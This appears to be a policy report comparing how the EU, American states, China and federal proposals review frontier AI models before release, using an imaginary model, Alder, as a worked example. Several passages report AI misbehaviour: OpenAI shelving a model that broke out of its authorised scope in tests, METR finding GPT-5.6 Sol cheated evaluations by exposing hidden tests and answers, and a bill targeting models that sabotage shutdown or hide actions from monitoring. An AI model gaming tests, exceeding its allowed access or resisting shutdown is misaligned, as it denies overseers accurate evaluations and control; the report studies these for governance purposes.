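### Illinois

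Illinois's SB 315 requires much the same release report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as due before deployment, while California and New York also accept publication at the time of deployment. Large developers must use a machine-readable format, so a researcher could collect every company's reports and compare them automatically. The comparison will be useful only if companies report comparable information, and the law doesn't require them to use the same tests.

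Illinois doesn't require large developers to publish a safety framework until January 2028, but those that operate in California already need one. Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit of each company's compliance, which doesn't hold up a release.

### A dangerous model in Europe and California

Alder is an imaginary model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer earns $2 billion a year, has signed the European Code, and plans to release Alder in Europe and California on Monday 15 March 2027.

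In one test, 40 biology graduates attempt harmless planning tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon. Half use Alder with its filters off, and the others have only the internet. Twelve of the 20 with Alder succeed, compared with five of the others. Hired testers then try to get the same help from the version that will go on sale, and get past its filters in six of 300 attempts. The company concludes that the filters and its checks for suspicious accounts make the risk acceptable.

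| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the company discloses | Test results, sample outputs, outside evaluators' available reports, safeguards and their limits, and the reasons for going ahead | Summaries of the risk assessment, its results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Who receives it | The AI Office, plus the public in summary form if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The public, on the company's website |
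| Deadline | 15 March, or early April if the AI Office accepts an interim report | 15 March |
| Whether release can go ahead | Yes, if the company finds the risk acceptable | Yes, unless this would break the company's own framework |

In Europe, the company must settle its framework by 1 March, two weeks before release. For biological weapons, the framework must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that Alder hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards needed at each level. Suppose it requires filters that stop 95% of attempts for a model this helpful to graduates. Alder's filters stop 98%, so it passes. If the company had chosen 99%, it would have to improve the filters before releasing the same model.

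A 98% block rate may also be less safe than it sounds. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting through at least once, unless the company closed the account first. The company has to justify accepting this risk in the Model Report. In California, it could probably summarise the result as "our filters blocked 98% of attempts" without explaining the risk from repeated attempts.

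In the test of the graduates, Alder raised the success rate from 25% to 60%, but with only 20 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 64 percentage points. An official in Brussels would have enough detail to notice this and ask for a larger trial, while a reader in California might see only that Alder "gave some additional help". The company couldn't lawfully claim that Alder gave no help, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

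The company could still argue that the result isn't a catastrophic risk. California's definition requires "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. The company might say that Alder only helped graduates find and combine published material. This argument would be harder to make in Europe, where the Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors.

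Under SB 53, the release could be unlawful only if it broke the company's own framework. Breaking the framework can lead to a fine, as Kodama and Chen note, but the company can also change it. SB 53 appears to allow a company with a 99% requirement to lower it to 95% on 14 March, release Alder the next day, and publish the change and its justification by 13 April. In Europe, the company would have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, with an account of what changed and why.

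The European process informs officials better, but a reader in Paris may learn no more than one in Los Angeles. The Code requires a public summary only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the company can remove sensitive details. Many companies will publish the same system card everywhere. If the European work takes too long, the company can release Alder in America first, since the Model Report isn't due until the model reaches the European market.

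### The voluntary federal review

The federal government's voluntary review comes from President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Alder's developer could let officials start testing on 13 February, 30 days before release. The developer could also refuse the testing, or allow it and still release Alder on 15 March whatever the officials found.

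The federal government began testing models by agreement before the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release that year. They published their results a few weeks later.

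Government testers can contribute knowledge that a company doesn't have. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge and helped the company build a filter for conversations involving it. A company can't lawfully do this alone, because much of what its staff would need to know is classified. In Alder's case, government biologists might recognise that a seemingly minor piece of advice solves one of the hardest problems in making a weapon. The company could then strengthen its filters before 15 March.

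Officials can't use a voluntary review to order the company to wait, but they might respond to a bad result with another power, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic earlier in 2026. That possibility gives companies a reason to take the government's advice seriously, but it may make them reluctant to share a model that has a serious fault, especially while the criteria remain confidential.

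### China's filing system

China already has something close to an approval gate. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people, it must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this includes most general-purpose chatbots.

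The company assesses the service itself or hires someone else to do it. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can also test the model before the national regulator makes the final decision. Although the procedure is formally a "filing", a company can't fully open the service to the public until the regulator accepts it. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the regulator cleared the first group of services.

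A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment should cover. A national standard with similar requirements replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document listed 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
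- violations of other people's rights, including their privacy
- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine

The company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. To prevent companies from passing by making a model refuse everything sensitive, the document required the model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions, including ones about Chinese politics and history.

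These pass marks give companies a much clearer target than "unreasonable risk", but Alder could meet them and still help someone make a weapon. The 2024 document urged companies to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. The 90% figure would also be far too low for them, because a model could pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for working instructions for a weapon.

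China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so an approval gate for AI can handle many applications. Chinese companies have also kept producing competitive models, though nobody knows how much sooner they would have released them without the gate. This experience is only partly relevant to frontier safety, because checking a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden content is easier than finding out whether the chatbot could help a determined graduate through months of laboratory work.

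The system also leaves out models that a company uses only internally or offers only to people outside mainland China. An app built on a model that has passed can usually go through a simpler local registration, so the regulator doesn't have to check the same model again. But the app's developer may have connected the model to new tools that the original tests didn't cover.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

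In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent with this fault, if asked to look for weaknesses in one server, might break into a neighbouring one because that was the easiest way to finish the task. The attack on Hugging Face that summer had given OpenAI good reason to take this seriously.

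The public learned from the press that OpenAI had decided not to release the model. A company has to publish California's transparency report only when it deploys a model, and has to send the AI Office a Model Report only when it puts one on the market, so neither rule required OpenAI to disclose the results. "Not reliably" could mean failing once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand, and the model might have read a harmless file or damaged another company's system. A full Model Report would have to include these details.

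OpenAI's decision shows that a company with strong competitors can hold back a valuable, expensive model at the last gate without being ordered to. But one known case can't show how often companies do this, or how many models with similar faults they release after deciding that the risk is acceptable. Shelving a public release also doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model.

If OpenAI fixes the fault and releases a later version, the Code would require it to report all test results relevant to understanding that version's risks. These should include the earlier failures if the new version comes from the same model, because officials would want to know whether OpenAI had removed the tendency or only taught the model to pass the test. In its summary for California, OpenAI could more easily focus on the final assessment.

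A law could require companies to report confidentially to regulators whenever they delay or cancel a release because of a safety test. Regulators could then warn other developers about the problem the test found. But a company could avoid reporting by blaming the delay on costs or poor performance, so the duty would work better if it depended on the test result instead of the company's stated reason.

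### New and modified models

A release report quickly goes out of date if the company keeps improving the model. All three state laws require another report for a "substantially modified" version. In California and New York, large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to require one. One company might use a certain rise in test scores, and another any new training run. Because developers have to publish these rules, outsiders can at least criticise a bad one before the company uses it.

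Europe's Code gives more direction, requiring a company to update its Model Report if it has good reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more compute at the time of use, serious incidents, near misses and better tests. If the company deliberately changes a model, it has to finish the new risk assessment and update the report before it puts the change on the market. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

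Suppose customers complain in May that Alder refuses too many ordinary biology questions, and the company decides to loosen its filters. Alder's weights and most of its test scores would stay the same. But the filters were the main reason Alder was considered safe enough to release, so in Europe the company would almost certainly have to reassess the risk before loosening them. In California it would need to publish a new transparency report only if its framework treats a weaker filter as a substantial modification. If the framework mentions only new training, the company could make the change without a new report.

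Frequent updates make even a good rule hard to follow. A company that changes Alder every two weeks produces 26 versions a year. If every full evaluation takes four weeks (20 business days), one team can complete only 13 a year. Either customers would often be two versions ahead of the evaluators, or the company would have to release updates less often. The Code reduces the work by letting companies reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so a faster model with the same abilities wouldn't need another trial with 40 graduates.

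The Code also has lighter rules for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new version with one that has already gone through a full assessment, or that was on the market before the Code came out. The new version must pose no materially different danger and score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless increases. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary. This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of Alder. In a long series of upgrades, the company would have to keep the same older model as its baseline.

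The definition of "release" can matter as much as the definition of "modified". California counts giving a model to a few selected customers as deployment, so the report is due then rather than when the public gets access. Giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company could call a large trial with paying customers an "evaluation" and postpone the report until the trial was over. A limit on the number of testers, or a rule that any paid use counts as deployment, would make this harder without delaying genuine safety tests.

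## Who reviews a report and who can stop a model

Officials in Europe and the American states can still act after a developer has filed its report and released the model. The European Commission can test the model itself and tell the company to withdraw it, but the states mostly have to rely on fines.

### Europe's powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to dangerous models.

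Suppose an official at the AI Office reads the Model Report for Alder, the imaginary model that helped biology graduates plan laboratory work, and notices that the trial had only 40 participants. She can ask the developer for documents and other information the Commission needs to check that the company has followed the law. If the answers don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate Alder or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a large-scale risk, even if it hasn't found a fault in the report.

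If a trial with 200 graduates confirms that Alder is a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act calls these "requests", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder's developer earns $2 billion a year, so it could be fined up to $60 million. The same maximum fine applies if a company withholds access or supplies misleading information.

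Before fining a company, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The company can also challenge an order to withdraw the model, but the order normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

These powers are broad but probably slow. A new trial could take months, and Alder could stay on sale throughout. The Commission also has to know that something is wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The duty to report depends on how officials interpret the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a company may decide in good faith that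 it has nothing to report.

### Fines and audits in the American states

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The attorney general can bring a civil case against a large developer that fails to file or publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Alder's developer earns in less than five hours.

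New York's maximum penalty is also $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set these at $10 million and $30 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. An auditor can find what officials wouldn't see in a published summary, such as a test the company promised but never ran. But the audit measures compliance with a framework the company wrote, so Alder's developer could pass with filters that are too weak.

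The effect of these laws will depend largely on how seriously the states use them. If a state never questions the reports it receives, companies will learn that any report is acceptable. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will influence AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the federal government stopped two frontier models without using an AI-specific law. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

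The Commerce Department had imposed the controls on Claude Fable after learning of a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. LawAI takes no side on whether the department was right to act, but it criticises how the department acted. The government seems to have been unprepared, and it used powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have covered the case. Anthropic also got no due process, meaning a fair way to contest the decision.

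Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review, so it can move quickly. The law may not cover a chatbot, because the department's older guidance on cloud computing generally treated using a program over the internet as a service, not an export of the program.

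The lack of procedure was a bigger problem because the Trump administration and Anthropic were already in a political dispute. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The vulnerability may have fully justified the suspension, but without a public finding and a hearing, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the suspension was a safety decision or part of that dispute.

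### Proposed powers to stop a model

Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several ways to stop a model under a law written for AI. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from releasing models unless they take part in federal testing.

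OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would also require an evaluation, but the evaluator could not block release. The newest of these proposals, none of which is law, is the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Duration | Appeal |
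|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developing, releasing or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | Hearing at the department, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | Federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Draft not published | Draft not published | Draft not published |
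| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer doesn't take part in testing or withholds materials | The ban applies automatically | None for the model, since there is no pass mark | Until the developer complies | No special procedure |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None | The developer | None | The developer may release once the review deadline passes | None needed |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Sponsors promise due process |

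#### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary the widest power in the table, because that power covers training and internal use as well as release. Suppose the Act were in force, Alder's developer planned to release it on 15 March 2027, and a government test that week showed that Alder could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

The Secretary would start with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, he would have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. If he served the order on 15 March, the company would have until 25 March to ask for a hearing. The department would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 24 April at the latest. It would have to share its evidence and show that the evidence was "adequate"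 to support the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate", but federal contracting rules use "adequate evidence" to mean information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard.

The provisional order would expire by 29 April. To keep Alder off the market after that, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a *final order*, which could last until 28 July. He could renew it for 90 days at a time if he made a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point. If the company fixed the problem sooner, it could ask him to lift the order, and he would have 14 days to answer.

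The company could then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. The judge could overturn it if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious" (roughly, if the department ignored important evidence or failed to give a sensible reason), but not just because she would have weighed the evidence differently. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order before the final one. Alder could therefore be off the market for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

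The Secretary's order could shut Alder down completely, or it could only ban its use for biology, limit it to certain customers, or restrict it while a particular safeguard was missing. Unless he decided otherwise, the order would also cover retrained versions of Alder and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't release the same abilities under a new name. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

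The Secretary would find it hardest to show that a catastrophe is imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". If Alder's filters stop 98% of attempts, its developer could argue that no particular attack is impending, while the government could reply that someone among millions of users will eventually get through. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials could act before such harm occurs, but they would have to rely on test results, which companies will dispute.

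#### Anthropic's draft and the role of judges

Anthropic's draft sets a similar level of harm but limits the causes to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington, D.C. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

This would protect companies from a repeat of June 2026, so it isn't surprising that the company affected wants it. It would also make political pressure less effective, because a federal judge doesn't depend on the president to keep her job. The obvious drawback is delay, although federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. A judge with no technical staff would find it harder to decide between two sets of experts who disagree about whether a model can help make a virus.

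Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The draft would override some state laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if the draft is strong enough.

The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only one federal officials can use for actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a smaller danger might still be able to use export controls. In that case, the company might not have the right to a hearing that it would have under the Act's procedure.

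There may also be a constitutional reason to go to a judge. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that a government order restricting the open release of a model, or access to it through a programming interface, would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts rarely allow. The paper says a model's weights themselves are unlikely to count as protected speech, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

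If courts treat these orders as restraints on speech, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could be struck down. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the ban was justified. Anthropic's draft requires the government to do this from the start. Under the House bill, the company would have to sue, usually after weeks without access to a court. Judges might accept this for a weapon-making tool, but the bill's sponsors could reduce the risk by letting a court review provisional orders.

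#### Taking part in federal tests

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill works more like a strict duty to disclose than the approval gate it resembles. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, including code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without doing this would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

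The programme would test models in secret and give each company a formal report on the risks. But the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet, so if Alder's developer cooperated fully, it could release Alder even if the department found that the model could help make a weapon. The company might not even have to wait for the results, because the bill requires participation but doesn't say when a test must be finished.

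The programme's main purpose is to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licences and certification. The bill would also require it to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. A department with the weights of every leading model could learn a lot in that time, but would also become a very attractive target for thieves.

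#### Other emergency powers

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to a real waiting-period gate. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release. The NSA would have 30 days to test it for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend that by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

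The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on models already in use. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or stop their systems, so that an order could take effect quickly. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitoring. Unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's.

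The response would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials might first have a company limit access or disable one ability, and later check its compliance through audits or inspections. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is a second reason it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

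### Licensing the company

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that the government license AI companies through charters instead of approving each stage of development. National banks in the United States already work this way. Each needs a charter from a federal regulator, which can inspect it at any time. The regulator doesn't approve every loan, but it can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, remove its managers or, as a last resort, take away its charter.

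A charter would solve some of the problems with defining a gate. A developer couldn't avoid review by calling a new model an update, keeping it inside the company or adding more reinforcement learning, because the duties would apply to everything the developer does. The regulator could also judge things that change slowly, such as the company's security and whether its safety staff have any authority.

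But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. If a regulator learned on 10 March that Alder was dangerous, it would need the power to stop Alder specifically. Revoking the charter would close a business with millions of customers and thousands of employees, and few officials would dare to do that over one test result. A charter would therefore work better alongside emergency orders than in place of them.

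### Who does the reviewing

The power to stop a model is useful only if someone can tell when to use it. Government staff can see classified information and don't depend on the developer for their pay. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer said outside testers can help companies but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

But government reviewers need money and skilled people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, receives $15 million a year. An early federal draft from June would have raised this to $100 million and let CAISI pay experts above the normal civil service scale, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act dropped that plan. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, still wants Congress to fund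 CAISI generously. It wants CAISI to develop testing methods and other officials to handle licences and enforcement.

Officials can have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and its Secretary serves a president who wants the AI boom to continue. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on a suspected chip-smuggling case. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the inquiry finds, a single official shouldn't be the only safeguard. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to send Congress every emergency order within three days, but that doesn't help if he decides not to issue one.

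#### Auditors and verifiers paid by the company

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private reviewers. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough, including for internal use.

The bill has several rules meant to keep these reviewers honest. An auditor and a developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't tone it down first. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate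 remedy.

But the developer still chooses its verifier. If only about five companies need one, a verifier with two clients would lose half its income by upsetting one of them. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes one reason to be careful.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of paying auditors can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for a group of factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their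 pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's intentions. Still, Congress could copy the basic design by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from fees shared by all developers.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the department. Developers could pay them, again as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome, and the evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Registration can be a much weaker check than a licence, because a register could be little more than a list of names. The House bill requires an applicant for a licence to show that it is independent and get its testing methods approved.

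Government examiners would avoid these problems. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let private reviewers take over later, but only with the government's approval. The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies, using government reviewers could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry, provided the government can hire the staff.

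#### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company are much more likely than an outside auditor to notice a problem like OpenAI's message board, because they can follow a model from one checkpoint to the next, read internal messages and talk to the engineers.

The independence of evaluators working inside a company depends on who can remove them. METR worked inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Federal examiners would have a legal right to stay and could take their findings to someone with the power to act. Both kinds of evaluator could grow too close to the companies they evaluate. Rotating them between companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors, would help, but they would need months to learn the systems at each new company.

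### When the deadline passes

Under both OpenAI's blueprint and Gottheimer's bill, a company could release its model if the government didn't finish its review in time. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the evaluator's capacity limits how effective such a gate can be.

A fairly small agency could meet the deadlines. Suppose five companies each release six major models a year, and each review takes six specialists four weeks. The 30 reviews would take 720 specialist-weeks, or about 16 full-time specialists working 45 weeks a year. But companies often release models close together to answer a competitor, and three reviews in the same month would require 18 specialists at once. If each company released an update every two weeks and the agency had to review them all, it would need nearly 70.

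A federal government shutdown can also stop reviews. The one in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so a 30-day deadline could have passed while the reviewers were off work.

Even when reviewers finish, a deadline can affect their judgement, because a reviewer with two days left and an unanswered question is obviously tempted to let it go. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Economists at the FDA disputed the data, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

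A law could reduce these problems without making every company wait indefinitely. It could start the review period only when the developer has submitted everything the reviewers need, and pause it while they wait for answers. It could also require a senior official to sign a public statement whenever a model goes on sale before its review is finished. Companies would still get a decision in a reasonable time, and Congress would learn how often models are sold without a finished review.

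### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The promises could still help a board committee or an auditor learn of a problem that would otherwise stay with one team. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But no official can use the accord to hold back a model, and a company can leave the accord without paying a fine.

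Two weeks earlier, a group of organisations had warned the Senate about this kind of arrangement. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they welcomed recent voluntary commitments but said that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy supports that warning. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This was the best-known promise of its kind, and other companies later wrote similar policies. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

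Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would continue and set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that some of the strongest safeguards in its old policy could not be achieved by one developer alone, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

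This argument has some merit. A pause by one company doesn't remove the danger if another company trains an equally powerful model a few months later. Changing the pledge openly was also more honest than keeping it and finding an excuse later.

But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when stopping became expensive, and the company removed it before that happened. The new condition may rarely apply, since Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decides whether its lead is significant. Chris Painter of METR also worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

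The company still cares about risk. It postponed its next pretraining run in November, although the new policy didn't require it to. But outsiders can't base their plans on a decision that depends on the judgement of a few executives, who can reverse it whenever they like.

State law doesn't fill this gap, because a company can change its published framework to avoid breaking it. The threat of a fine may even discourage strong promises, since a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. Because Anthropic's California framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise in the policy may not be enforceable.

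## Test errors and the cost of waiting

A regulator who can hold a model back can make two kinds of mistake. She can let through a model that helps someone cause a disaster, or she can keep a harmless one from people who would have benefited from it. A simple rule is to hold the model if

probability that it is dangerous × loss that holding would avert > cost of the delay

Tests help with the first term. Suppose that 5% of frontier models are dangerous, and that the tests flag 80% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator would see:

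| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

Most of the flagged models are safe because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If the tests catch only 40% of the dangerous models, 30 of them pass instead of 10, and a model that passes has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous.

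Suppose also that a 30-day delay costs the company and its customers $100 million. Dividing this by the probabilities gives the smallest loss that would justify a hold, provided that holding the model really would avert it:

| Test result | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $340 million | $575 million |
| Passed | $8.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

If the danger is a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage, the regulator should hold a flagged model when the tests are good and release it when they are poor, because a flag from a poor test is weaker evidence. If the danger is a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, under the rule she should apparently hold every model, including those that pass, because a 1.2% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of about $12 billion, far more than the cost of the delay.

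But a hold averts a loss only if someone uses the time to learn about the model or fix it. Otherwise the model is just as dangerous after 30 days, and the regulator has only postponed the loss. Suppose another month of testing would catch one in ten of the dangerous models that passed. The hold is then worth about $1.2 billion, which easily justifies the delay. If the extra month would catch only one in 200, the hold is worth $58 million, which doesn't justify it. For the largest dangers, the decision therefore depends less on the size of the loss than on how much further testing would reveal.

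### Three readings for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

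METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks. If a law required a hold at 40 hours, the model would avoid the hold under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, and trigger it under either of the others. Each method can be defended. Stealing the answer doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it does show that the model can find and exploit a weakness in someone else's software, which may be the regulator's main worry.

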